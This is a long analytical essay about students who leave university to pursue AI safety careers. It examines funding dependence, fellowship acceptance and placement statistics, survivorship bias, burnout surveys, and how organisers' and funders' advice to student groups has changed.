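A person's bargaining power over a job depends on their next best option, and the employer usually has some idea of what that is. Suppose an organisation offers a young researcher $65,000 to work on a project they think is pointless. If their alternative pays $55,000, the median for workers with some college but no degree, refusing costs them $10,000 a year, which can be enough to make them accept without any threat. If it pays $82,000, the median for workers with a bachelor's degree, they gain $17,000 a year by refusing, and they can tell the employer so.

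Safety researchers sometimes have to tell an employer that its product isn't safe, and this is easier for someone who could find another good job within a month. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. The employee spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation.

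Nonprofit jobs avoid the commercial pressure but depend on a few donors. Transformer reports that federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field rely on private donors who are particularly concerned about AI. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million for work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It funds Kairos, and a few similar donors support MATS and other training programmes. A student's club budget, fellowship and first salary could therefore all come from the same few people. A single change of strategy could end all three, though the student might have thought they were separate sources of support.

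The FTX Future Fund, which began making grants only in 2022, was one of the largest funders until it collapsed within days that November. When its leaders resigned on 10 November, they warned that it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and the people handling the bankruptcy later tried to recover money that some charities had received. Someone who had left university because of one of those promises would have lost their income through no fault of their own, just as other grantees were applying to the remaining funders.

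A reader replying to the Stanford student that week worried that computer science students who wanted to work on alignment would take jobs at big technology companies and never return. That would have been a loss for the field, but being able to get those jobs gave the students bargaining power. They could wait out the shortage on a good salary, while someone with no degree and a short CV might have had to take whatever work they could get.

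The risk of relying on a single funder is probably smaller now because AI companies pay safety staff from their own money and Coefficient Giving has several donors. But funders who share a view of AI may change their minds at the same time, and companies also cut staff.

Besides a degree, savings can give a person leverage because they allow time to say no. The Canadian graduate who finished with doubts about the degree was living on savings while applying for fellowships. Published code and research also help, as does a right to return to university. An experienced engineer who never went to college may have more leverage than a new graduate with loans.

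Students who join the field gain contacts faster than any other kind of leverage, and those contacts count for a lot within it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet "a random person from the internet". But his recommendation would mean little to a bank or a hospital, which would have to judge the same person on their degree and work history.

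## Whether those who switched found work in AI safety

Students make most of their contacts in the field after a programme or employer accepts them, and the best-known programmes reject nearly all applicants. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Those who got in will probably do well, judging by what earlier fellows report, but hardly anyone has checked what happens to those who were rejected.

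### The odds of getting in

An AI model first screened the applications and removed about a tenth. Selection based mainly on scores for skill and experience then reduced the remaining 1,991 people to 804, who applied to individual mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 63 of those went on a waiting list. This analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website, but it is consistent with MATS's *Summer 2026*, which gives a cohort size of 120.

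Places at MATS used to be much easier to get. Someone at MATS wrote that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The programme has grown, but so has demand. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 878 completed applications for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth.

People who apply to MATS again do better. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. This doesn't prove that reapplying improves anyone's chances, because people who did badly and gave up aren't in the comparison. MATS also says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. That is encouraging for someone who has a job or degree to continue between attempts, but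 someone who left university to apply has to pay for the months in between.

One rejection is weak evidence that a person lacks ability. Over three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them, according to MATS (2026). Mentors only rate the people they accept, so the test may still separate strong applicants from hopeless ones, but selection near the cut-off could be close to random. Personal judgements can be wrong too. In 2015 a senior person in the field told one newcomer that they probably weren't smart enough for alignment, and two years later admitted being wrong.

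Applying to several programmes improves the odds of an offer, but nobody knows by how much. If five programmes each accepted 5.7% of applicants and decided independently, an applicant would have about a 25% chance of at least one offer. Most people's chance is probably lower, because programmes look for similar things and the strongest candidates get several offers.

This affects the worked example of a student with three years of study left. The break-even point was about 4.6 years with a 50% chance of a role, but it falls to about 3.6 years with a 25% chance. Leaving without an offer is then the better choice only if AI takes over safety research no later than about seven months after the student would have graduated. The example also assumes a lasting role, which a fellowship isn't.

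### More applicants than jobs

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work. The same author estimated 400 for 2022, so the field added a net total of roughly 230 a year. The author said the count missed some organisations, and 80,000 Hours now puts the field at a few thousand people, so 1,100 is probably too low for today.

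Programmes are training people much faster than that. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 alone. That is about twice the 2025 estimate of the size of the whole field. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, cites Żurek's estimate as a sign that the field is least short of junior researchers.

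Some of these fellows will return to a degree or take a second fellowship, so they won't all be looking for jobs at once. But if 80% of them were to work in AI safety, which is about what several programmes report for past fellows, the field would need room for 1,600 to 2,000 more people from a single year. Unless the field is growing several times as fast as it did up to 2025, or the total includes many people from less selective programmes, the fellows of 2026 will do worse than earlier ones, and a student who relies on the old figures will be too optimistic.

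Employers say they are short of people to supervise beginners. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore want people who need little supervision. They value references from researchers they trust above credentials, interviews and publications.

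The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Experienced engineers notice bad AI-written code that beginners often accept. Someone with short timelines could take the expected fall in demand as a reason to start work before the junior jobs disappear. But AI could take over those jobs before a student who leaves early gets one, and the student would then need the judgement that employers say beginners lack.

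Beginners also compete with mid-career professionals for some jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with seven people involved in hiring and 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who had 15 years' experience on average. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. A candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Most of the professionals had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and other preparation.

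Positions still stayed open for months. One hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified to advance, which suggests that caution about hiring the wrong person explains some of the vacancies. Other hiring managers found that people with impressive CVs did badly in work trials. These interviews covered people making a serious effort to switch, so they offer little evidence about someone who got a job through a friend after one conversation. None of the professionals was described as a student.

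### What fellows report afterwards

Programmes publish encouraging figures about the people they accept. On its website in November 2026, MATS said that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier advert for its summer programme, MATS said that 80% of pre-2025 alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The 75% and 80% figures cover different groups, and MATS doesn't explain its method for either, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that prospects got worse.

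Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that runs Astra, similarly reports that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at places including OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research.

Anthropic says that more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts of its programme received a full-time offer, but that it doesn't guarantee one. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) gives a range of 25% to 50%. Anthropic planned its pilot for only 10 to 15 fellows, and 40% of a group that size is four to six people. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical professionals, though people at other career stages could apply.

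Clay made the widest count in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and relied on AI tools and his own judgement, so he calls the result a rough indication. Another 4.5% or so, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A critic of those companies might count them as a loss to the field, since they may be helping to build the systems that worry people in AI safety.

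| Figure | What it shows | Response rate | Time since the programme | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, website | 75% of pre-2026 alumni in the field | Not given | About ten months or more | Not stated |
| MATS, earlier alumni survey | 78% say a publication "possibly" or "probably" depended on MATS | 46% | Varies by cohort | More than half of those asked |
| MATS, survey in the third quarter of 2025 | Most of the 123 who replied work in AI safety | Not given | Weeks to several years | Less engaged alumni |
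| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | About 80% of 647 people in the field | Not a survey | Varies, and some are still fellows | People who don't list a fellowship on LinkedIn |
| Constellation, Astra | Over 80% of the first cohort in full-time roles | Not given | Not given | Not stated |
| Anthropic, fellows | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Not a survey | Not given | Fellows who found work elsewhere |

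In the 2025 MATS survey, a table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, but the summary beside it gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. Some cohorts in the table have only four or six people. MATS calls the survey results an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

Non-response can greatly distort a survey's estimate of how many alumni work in the field. If 123 of a programme's 400 alumni reply and 90% of those are in the field, but only half of the others are, the true share is 62%. Talos, a European policy fellowship, is easier to check because it gives the counts behind its percentage (58 of 83 alumni, or 70%). Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles within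 six months" but doesn't define such a role or say how many people it asked.

In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs, 24 mentioned connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. A hiring manager who trusts that mentor may hire someone despite their limited experience. Applicants who don't get into MATS miss out on the reference as well as the training, so even among people of equal ability, those who succeed early are more likely to succeed later.

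### Some individual careers

Alice Blair left MIT and Adam Kaufman left Harvard, and both found a first job in AI safety without a degree. When Forbes interviewed them, it was too early to tell how they would fare if those jobs ended. Nikola Jurković graduated, so his career since then is evidence about staying enrolled rather than leaving.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes the best-documented failed attempt. Its author spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano, an established researcher, arranged funding that covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The author settled on $5,000 a month, which seemed a lot for a student but had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without work. When the money ran out, two funds rejected applications for more, and the author knew of no alignment organisation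 that would hire a remote worker.

The author blamed nobody else. The research hadn't been obviously good enough for Christiano to keep funding it, and the author hadn't built strong relationships with people who could have persuaded the two funds. The author doesn't say in the post whether they were a student during those years. They use the title to urge readers to stay in the field, and a later note on their profile mentions "projects we're sponsoring" through an organisation called Ashgro. They seem to have returned in a supporting role, so even this failure may have been temporary.

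Another person quit a job in 2017 to study machine learning. They followed a curriculum that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and checked the plan with several people, including an adviser at 80,000 Hours. After a year they had applied to OpenAI, to a small nonprofit called Ought, and perhaps to a couple of others, but received no offers. They went back to web development, first at a start-up that promised some machine learning work later, and eventually became a senior developer. They regard the attempt as one of their failures, but they had a profession to return to, which a student who withdraws in second year often does not.

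A third person wrote that they wished they had given up on AI safety earlier. They thought it might have helped if someone had told them plainly that they weren't good enough, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. They now have a well-paid, relaxed job in practical machine learning, which suggests that at least some of their skills transferred. They didn't say whether they had left a degree. None of these three accounts is clearly about a student. Two of the attempts began before 2020, when there were fewer programmes but also fewer applicants.

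### How a career stalls

These accounts and the recent reports on hiring suggest how people get stuck, although no single person describes every step. It often begins with studying alone, because without a supervisor it is hard to know whether they are learning the right things or when they have learned enough to apply. After a year of careful study, they may be better at machine learning but have nothing an employer can check.

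Applying to programmes then takes longer than most people expect. Applications for the winter 2027 MATS programme closed on 6 September 2026, offers went out in November and the fellowship starts on 19 January. Someone who applied at the deadline and was accepted waits more than four months to start, and someone who was rejected may have waited two months for an answer. Other programmes have their own dates and tests, so a person can be busy with applications for most of a year and do very little research.

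Rejection letters from AI safety programmes rarely explain what went wrong. Someone who gets two generic sentences can't tell whether they narrowly missed a place or should try something else. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collected letters from more than 20 programmes and found that almost all of them advised people to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. Some programmes gave more specific replies. A colleague of the author who reached the third stage at MATS received long comments on their work test, and ML4Good, a training programme, had seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant.

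Clay found that 11.1% of the people he studied did another fellowship after the one he counted, including about 20% of ERA fellows and about 7% of MATS fellows. A second fellowship isn't always a bad sign because, as one reader pointed out, some people need three months of money and mentoring to change careers and others need six. But a person can seem to be making progress through two or three programmes and still have no job when the last stipend ends.

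A nine-month research grant pays for perhaps six months of concentrated work if the researcher has to spend the rest finding the next grant, and the results may come too late to support that application. Employment is steadier. One person who turned down independent research to join the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism said the benefits included regular feedback, private healthcare and a record that outside employers would understand. A year later, they were about 60% sure they had chosen well.

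A person's chances of finding work outside AI safety depend partly on what they can show for the time they spent on it. Programming, statistics and experience running experiments are useful in many jobs. Knowledge of which alignment proposals have failed, or a good reputation on an online forum, will matter much less to employers outside the field. An unexplained year without work may also put some employers off, and a person without a degree will have more to explain.

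A clear stopping date limits the damage. One person who had taken time off for similar reasons advised returning to the job market within four to six months unless there was progress that somebody else was excited about, and certainly within a year. They warned that they had taken their time off in a different economy. The advice is still useful because it judges progress by another person's interest, and someone studying alone can nearly always feel that they are improving.

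### The people nobody counted

Reporters and programme staff can easily reach people who found jobs at AI safety organisations, but those who went home, re-enrolled or took other work often have no reason to announce it.

Interviewing only people who work in AI safety can give a misleading picture of how often switching succeeds. Suppose 40 students leave for AI safety. Ten have an offer first, and eight of them are still in the field two years later. The other 30 leave without an offer, and six of them get in. A reporter who visits AI safety offices could find the 14 who succeeded but would miss the other 26. The reporter also couldn't tell that the success rate was 80% for students with an offer and 20% for the rest.

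Programmes could produce better evidence with information they already hold. None of the 17 that Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison with rejected applicants. She proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should have similar ability and motivation, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the fellowship. Researchers could use public profiles to check who was working full time in AI safety 18 months after the decision. Many programmes take only 12 to 60 people at a time, so they would have to combine their results. They would also need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using the data.

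Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster, and that many would already have had a job if anybody had offered one. He also said that Coefficient Giving had assessed MATS in detail. Those assessments may be good, but they remain private, so a student deciding whether to apply can't read them. Speed is a reasonable aim for a programme whose staff expect AGI soon, but it means that the 75% of alumni in the field include people who would have got there anyway. In an earlier MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen were likely to keep trying to enter the field.

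Even a perfect study of this kind would measure the effect of a fellowship, not of leaving university, because many applicants have already graduated and others would take part during a break. A study of leaving would have to compare students who left with students who seriously considered it but stayed, matched on grades, research experience and year of study. It should also separate students who had an offer from those who didn't. Otherwise the students who left will look more successful simply because students with offers are more likely to leave.

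A study would have to list the students before knowing how they fared, then check on all of them after perhaps 18 months and again after five years. It should include students who went back to university. Returning could be the right decision, and excluding them would make leaving look safer or more successful than it was. The study should also record whether students who stayed at university got into AI safety later. If half of them did, the fact that someone left and got a job at Redwood would be much weaker evidence for leaving early.

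An organiser at the University of Chicago has mentioned three students there who dropped out, without saying what became of them. Jurković estimated that about ten students in Boston had left or taken leave. As a first step, one person who knew these groups could ask all 13 or so what they are doing now and whether they had an offer when they left. Thirteen answers wouldn't give a reliable success rate, but they would cover people that no programme's alumni survey is likely to reach.

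## Burnout and distress among those who switched

Nobody has measured how students who changed their plans for AI safety feel a year or two later. Some people who made similar switches have written about exhaustion, guilt and fear, and a few surveys have covered wider groups, such as effective altruists. Many of these sources use "burnout" for almost any kind of distress.

### What burnout means

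The World Health Organization describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that a person hasn't managed successfully. Its three parts are exhaustion, cynicism about the job or mental distance from it, and a sense of achieving little. The organisation classes burnout as an occupational problem, not a medical condition.

The usual measure of burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire on how often someone has feelings such as being drained by their work. It has a separate score for each of the three parts of burnout, because a person can be exhausted and still believe in the job. There is also a version for students.

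Fear about AI differs from burnout in that someone can lie awake after reading a forecast and still like their job and do it well. Depression usually affects a person's whole life, including things unrelated to work. Someone disappointed with a movement has lost faith in its people or ideas but may have plenty of energy for another cause. One person can have all four at once, but shorter hours won't do much for someone who expects to die in 2028, and someone with depression may need a doctor more than a new job.

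### Being told you aren't good enough

In November 2022, a Stanford student announced that they were dropping out in a post called *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. They had heard that rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area had a burnout problem. (Rationalists are people who try to reason better and often worry about AI; many are also effective altruists.) The student didn't know whether burnout was more common there than elsewhere, but suspected that one big cause was belonging to a community that keeps hinting you aren't good enough and can't become so.

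The student was reacting to another post, which suggested that some alignment researchers would do more good by "buying time", or working to delay dangerous AI. The student took this as sorting people by a fixed level of ability. They argued that nobody can tell after one year how good a researcher someone will become, since the person almost certainly hasn't tried every way to improve. A reader replied that the other post had never told weaker researchers to stop working on alignment.

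The student urged people to make bigger bets and stop collecting credentials to impress other effective altruists. That could help people worn out by seeking approval, but a bigger bet also makes failure worse. A student who hears that they lack talent while still enrolled may have a miserable month, whereas one who has withdrawn may also have no income and no plan. The student wrote the post before leaving, so it is not evidence of how leaving affected them.

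The replies disagreed about discouraging people from the field. The newcomer who was told in 2015 that they probably weren't smart enough had by then studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. They found this "incredibly disheartening" and stayed only because other senior people encouraged them. The former aspiring researcher who now has a relaxed machine learning job wanted the field to keep discouraging weak candidates, arguing that pushing too many people into AI safety would make more people suffer as they themselves had. They also complained that guides to ordinary careers explain how to earn well and avoid burning out, while guides to AI safety careers are also trying to serve the movement.

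Both of them could be right about their own cases, since the senior person later admitted the 2015 verdict was a mistake. One commenter pointed out that medicine also turns people away at every stage, but medical applicants at least fail known requirements, while the 2015 newcomer had only one person's opinion to go on.

Research itself may add to the sense of achieving little, which is one of the three parts of burnout. Another commenter had heard from researchers that it takes at least six months, and more realistically one or two years, to tell whether someone's alignment research is any good. A beginner could easily feel this way for a year without doing anything wrong.

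### When the stakes forbid rest

One commenter on the post described how two beliefs can trap a person. The first is that humanity will probably die out and that everything else they value depends on preventing it, so a day off with their family seems like a betrayal. The second is that they will never be as good as the field's leading thinkers and might distract the people who matter by trying, so work feels useless. The only way out seems to be to get better, which means giving up even more of their life. The commenter expected this to end in a breakdown.

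The distress arises only in people who both think the stakes are enormous and doubt they have the talent to help. Those who think they are helping can be satisfied with their work, and those who expect the world to survive can take another job without much guilt.

The reasoning is mistaken because exhausted people do worse research. Spencer Greenberg, who runs a self-improvement website and was promoting a new book, made this point on an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. He said that Olympic athletes rest even if they care only about winning. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, found it helpful to accept that people have limits, but said it didn't get her "all the way" to feeling about rest as she thought she should.

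The commenter explained how the trap works but didn't say how many people had fallen into it. The most detailed account of a switch that harmed someone is a response to a survey by an EA group in Washington, DC, published with the respondent's permission. After joining a reading group and a fellowship in 2020, the respondent became convinced that EA needed them and left a career working with children. They were unhappy and unproductive for years, but kept going partly because many effective altruists they knew were also suffering and still working. They would now give about a third of their net worth to undo the switch.

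This person wasn't a student when they switched and doesn't say that their new work was about AI. Their account still matters for anyone making a similar decision, because they had planned for failure. They expected to rely on family support and return to their old career, but neither worked out, and they found they could no longer do the old job as well. Even a student with a right to return to university may come back in worse health than when they left.

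### What the surveys found

The most relevant survey is the one Greenberg's team ran for the podcast. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked for less than ten years on AI, other risks of human extinction, animal welfare or building the EA movement. The median respondent chose six items from a list of possible psychological difficulties. The most common were trouble switching off from work (68%), feeling like an impostor (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%). Forty-five percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

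Very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, so most of this distress was below the level of a clinical disorder. The 59% is also hard to interpret because it covers anyone who reported some experience of burnout, which Greenberg said could mean losing motivation or being too stressed to function. Scores on the Maslach questionnaire would have been easier to compare with other groups. Greenberg gave no response rate, and the results he described didn't separate people working on AI from those working on factory farming.

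One reader used a chatbot to find similar figures from universities. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey. The Harvard Crimson (2018) reported on a survey of about 500 economics PhD students, in which 18% had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety and 11% had recently had suicidal thoughts. These surveys used different questions, so they can't show which career is harder on people, but they suggest that graduate school would not necessarily have been healthier for a student who turned down a PhD for AI safety.

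Older surveys covered effective altruists as a whole. NunoSempere (2019), in *EA Mental Health Survey*, analysed answers from 303 people and warned readers not to take the estimates at face value. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* sought answers only from people who were already struggling and excluded four early respondents who weren't. Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas (2023), in *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, invited anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity. They found an average life satisfaction of 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018. They said that people with problems were probably more likely to respond, so the difference is weak evidence about effective altruists in general.

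| Survey | Who answered | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | 60–110 people in AI safety, animal welfare and related work | 59% had some experience of burnout | Small, with no comparison group |
| Jennings and colleagues, 2023 | About 187 effective altruists | 58% rated their mental health as good or better | Advertised heavily to people interested in mental health |
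| *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* | 322 effective altruists who were struggling | 65.8% wanted support with anxiety, 60.2% with depression and 49.1% with burnout | Left out people who were well |
| The Harvard Crimson, 2018 | About 500 economics PhD students | 18% had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety | A different field and different questions |

None of these surveys identifies students who dropped a degree or another career for AI safety, or compares them with students who stayed. The 2021 survey had 29 respondents under 21 but no question about whether they had changed their plans.

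The surveys could overstate or understate distress. People who are struggling are more likely to answer a questionnaire about mental health, which pushes the figures up. But people who have already left the field may never see it. An essay about disillusionment with EA describes members who give the movement years of their lives, slowly lose faith in it and then leave without the energy to explain why. A survey of people still in the field would miss anyone like that, and they may have been the worst affected.

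### Other explanations

Fear of catastrophe is the most obvious cause. Therapists told Rodriguez that some of their clients live in a constant mild state of emergency, where they keep checking the news and can't slow down. The Stanford student wrote as though doom was nearly certain. One reader pointed to a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median chance of 10% that people would fail to control AI, with catastrophic results. That chance is alarming, but far lower than the student's post implied.

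Fear can't be the whole explanation, because people who work on animal welfare answered the same survey, and many of them may not expect to die from AI. Some respondents also became less anxious once they started doing something concrete, according to the podcast summary by Rodriguez (2026), so the switch may have helped them. Another reader noted that the belief that makes people anxious also makes them work hard and find the work meaningful, so it would be hard to remove one effect without the other.

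Job insecurity would cause much of the same distress even if nobody thought about extinction. Many people in the field depend on a series of short programmes or grants, and repeated applications can wear anyone down. MATS checked on 18 former fellows five months after their funded extension ended. Six were doing independent research and three were unemployed, so half had no employer. One person argued that because AI safety has more money than academia, similar levels of distress in the two fields point to the burden of thinking about catastrophe. Another replied that the money doesn't make individual jobs secure. Postdocs usually have contracts of a year or more, whereas a research fellowship may last three months.

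A third possibility is bad management. In a discussion of an essay about emergencies and AI risk, one commenter said that the burnout they knew of came from poor working conditions, with heavy pressure and little power or support, or from relying on a promised community that turned out not to be there. The essayist agreed, and had heard people excuse bad conditions on the grounds that AI risk was an emergency and managers had no time to fix them. The essayist also suspected that some newcomers half-knowingly believe the promise of support because it lets them work harder for a while. A student who moves across the country to join a small nonprofit would be especially exposed to this, because they may have left their other friends behind.

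Chapin blames the movement's norms, and describes people who feel evil for wanting to relax or spend money on themselves, and some who feel guilty about wanting children. These examples are secondhand, but they are consistent with the guilt that 56% of Greenberg's respondents reported. Such norms could make an ordinary job exhausting even under a considerate manager.

Some people were probably unhappy before they switched. The analysis of the 2019 survey found signs that people with mental health problems were overrepresented, but didn't establish whether EA or the survey attracted them. One person who had become disillusioned with EA noticed a longer pattern. They had earlier been drawn to social justice groups with endless lists of injustices, then to academic economics with its ever-rising standards of proof. They warned others not to assume that EA was to blame. The machine learning specialist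 had given the Stanford student a similar warning.

### How to tell the causes apart

These explanations predict different things, so a good study could separate them at least partly.

| If the main cause is | Distress should |
|---|---|
| Being told you aren't good enough | Rise after harsh feedback, even among people with secure jobs |
| Fear of catastrophe | Rise when forecasts get worse, even if nothing changes at work |
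| Job insecurity | Fall when someone gets a permanent job, even if their forecast stays the same |
| Poor management or broken promises | Be concentrated in particular organisations |
| Earlier difficulties | Be about as high before the switch as after it |

The study would have to begin before people switched. A fellowship could invite all its applicants to fill in the Maslach questionnaire and a standard depression questionnaire, and repeat both after six and 18 months, including with those it rejected. An outside researcher should keep the answers, because few applicants would admit to depression if a mentor might see their answers. The researcher should also record who left a degree, how long each person's funding lasts and when they expect AGI.

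A shorter study could use sudden changes in the forecasts. The AI Futures Project moved its dates closer in April 2026, so a researcher who had surveyed people in the field in March could have surveyed them again in May to see whether their anxiety had risen. The causes of distress also affect each other. If managers neglect their staff because they believe the world is ending, the staff's exhaustion comes from both the belief and the management, and no questionnaire could neatly separate the two.

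### Friends who share the aim

Nikola Jurković's account is the clearest evidence that the same circumstances can be good for someone. When he started at Harvard, few students there took AGI seriously, and those who did had hardly anyone to talk to. His circle of friends gave him people to talk to. He calls spending time with people who see the situation as he does "uniquely sanity-preserving", and says his friends made his college experience about as good as it could have been.

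People without such friends describe the opposite. One person from Philadelphia, who had joined AI safety activities elsewhere before going home to an ordinary job, found it "a bit crazymaking" to think about the subject among people who showed so little understanding. In Greenberg's survey, 32% of respondents reported loneliness or isolation. Friends could plausibly also help with the trap, since someone who is sure they aren't good enough may believe a friend who disagrees.

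Things went well for Jurković, so he never had to test whether those friendships would survive failure or a change of mind. The student who restarted a university club had also enjoyed everyone's company before becoming estranged from it. Friends who share an aim may greatly help someone who is frightened or tired, but they are less help to someone who has begun to doubt the aim, unless that person can say so without losing them.

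## How student organisers and career advisers changed their advice

Since 2023, organisers, funders and career advisers have changed what they tell students and what they pay for. The reasons they gave were mostly the cost of a programme, how it looked on campus, or forecasts that AGI would arrive sooner. Few mentioned burnout or other harm to students. The plainest advice on dropping out came from individuals answering a friend or a stranger online.

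### Group support after the 2023 criticism

When Dave Banerjee criticised university groups in 2023, Jessica McCurdy replied that her team at CEA had been tracking the problems he described for a while. Some of the changes she listed may therefore be older than his post. CEA had published advice on how groups should handle arguments, though she thought the advice should perhaps have led with more concrete examples. CEA now paid stipends only to organisers who asked for them, and held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had done the work. Her team was considering ending the stipends altogether.

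Bigger changes came over the next two years. The reasons in the table come from Kairos, CEA's October 2024 review, Rose's *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (2024), and a note by CEA's Uni Groups Team in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* (2024).

| When | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | CEA stops guaranteeing stipends to organisers of new EA groups | The money could do more good elsewhere |
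| 2024 | CEA turns its support for AI safety groups into a separate organisation, Kairos | CEA wanted to concentrate on EA in general |
| December 2024 | Open Philanthropy closes its stipends to new undergraduate applicants | Other students often disliked them, and they were unusual |
| December 2024 | CEA skips its winter retreat for organisers and its next summer internship | Other work fitted its strategy better, and the team was small |
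| July 2025 | Open Philanthropy hands funding for AI safety groups to Kairos | A smaller organisation could give more tailored support |

None of these reasons concerns harm to students. The organisations may have had other, unpublished reasons, but CEA kept holding retreats, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had accepted Banerjee's view of them. It brought 37 organisers together for three days in January 2024 and held another retreat that August. McCurdy had said CEA could do more to make these events welcoming and intellectually humble, and an intern later studied best practice for the retreats that groups run themselves. In its review, though, CEA worried mainly that retreats took a lot of money and staff time. When CEA skipped the next winter's retreat, its Uni Groups Team was considering moving the event to the summer so that groups could prepare earlier.

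The decision on undergraduate pay was closer. Rose, who worked on these grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that its surveys of funded organisers showed that stipends raised their motivation and working hours, and that a few couldn't have organised without the money. But organisers also reported that other students tended to think badly of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning them. Rose described the choice as "spending weirdness points wisely", since an organiser who already has to explain unusual ideas shouldn't have to defend a salary as well.

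Banerjee objected to pay because of its effect on organisers and their groups, while Rose objected because of how it looked to everyone else. The change still removed one way for an undergraduate to finance a year away from a degree, although Open Philanthropy kept paying non-students to organise full time. In principle, an undergraduate could now be paid by the main funder for this work only after graduating or leaving. There is no report of anyone leaving for that reason, and there were few such jobs. CEA was paying only two full-time EA organisers at the time, according to its companion post on the change (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024).

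The harm to students that commenters on the two posts raised was the loss of the stipends. One organiser had expected to need a job to cover living costs, and said that studying, working and running a group at once hadn't seemed possible until a grant solved the problem. The organiser feared that only well-off students would be able to run groups in future. Another reader suggested keeping the stipends for students in financial need and capping them at ordinary campus wages. CEA replied that it was taking these concerns into account and would look into part-time pay again.

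Others argued about principle. One critic thought that a funder that passes up a good use of money to look frugal wastes money, and becomes harder to explain to the students it hopes to impress. A second reader answered that Open Philanthropy had never shown that paid organisers were better value than volunteers, and that a salary weakens an appeal to altruism. Neither discussed whether pay affected anyone's decision about a degree.

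### The organisers' guide of January 2025

By the start of 2025, some organisers had a new reason to change their methods. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* told organisers that human safety researchers would soon be largely obsolete. The guide grew out of a three-day workshop in Berkeley, though its author took sole responsibility for its views. Nearly all its recommendations follow from short AI timelines, so it still presents the work as urgent.

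The guide gave priority to graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, so it told groups to run selective courses for them and to favour small gatherings of well-informed members over large public events. It advised organisers who were already doing good research to protect their time for it. The author observed that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups had often been the organisers' own, and argued that it would therefore be a mistake to give up full-time research to run more meetings. The guide asked organisers without a research career to consider seriously whether they could have one within the same two or three years.

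Technically skilled students who couldn't contribute to safety research in three years might do better in governance, where there was less to learn before starting. The guide proposed a low-commitment way to test whether someone would like the work. Governments often invite public comments on planned rules, and a student can write one without leaving university, as a small research project, possibly with a professor supervising.

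One reader replied that undergraduates might be the better people to recruit in such a short period. The author found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve. Both accepted the deadline and disagreed only about whom to recruit. If the reader was right, organisers with short timelines would have more reason to recruit undergraduates, who would then hear more about urgency.

The guide does give distress as a reason for change. The author expected students to find it increasingly hard to combine coursework with the fear that they and everyone they loved would die soon, and thought emotional support could become a group's most important function. The author advised group leaders to take visible breaks, talk about how they coped, and arrange social events unrelated to AI. The author attributed the distress to developments in AI and academic pressure, and did not list recruitment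 as a cause.

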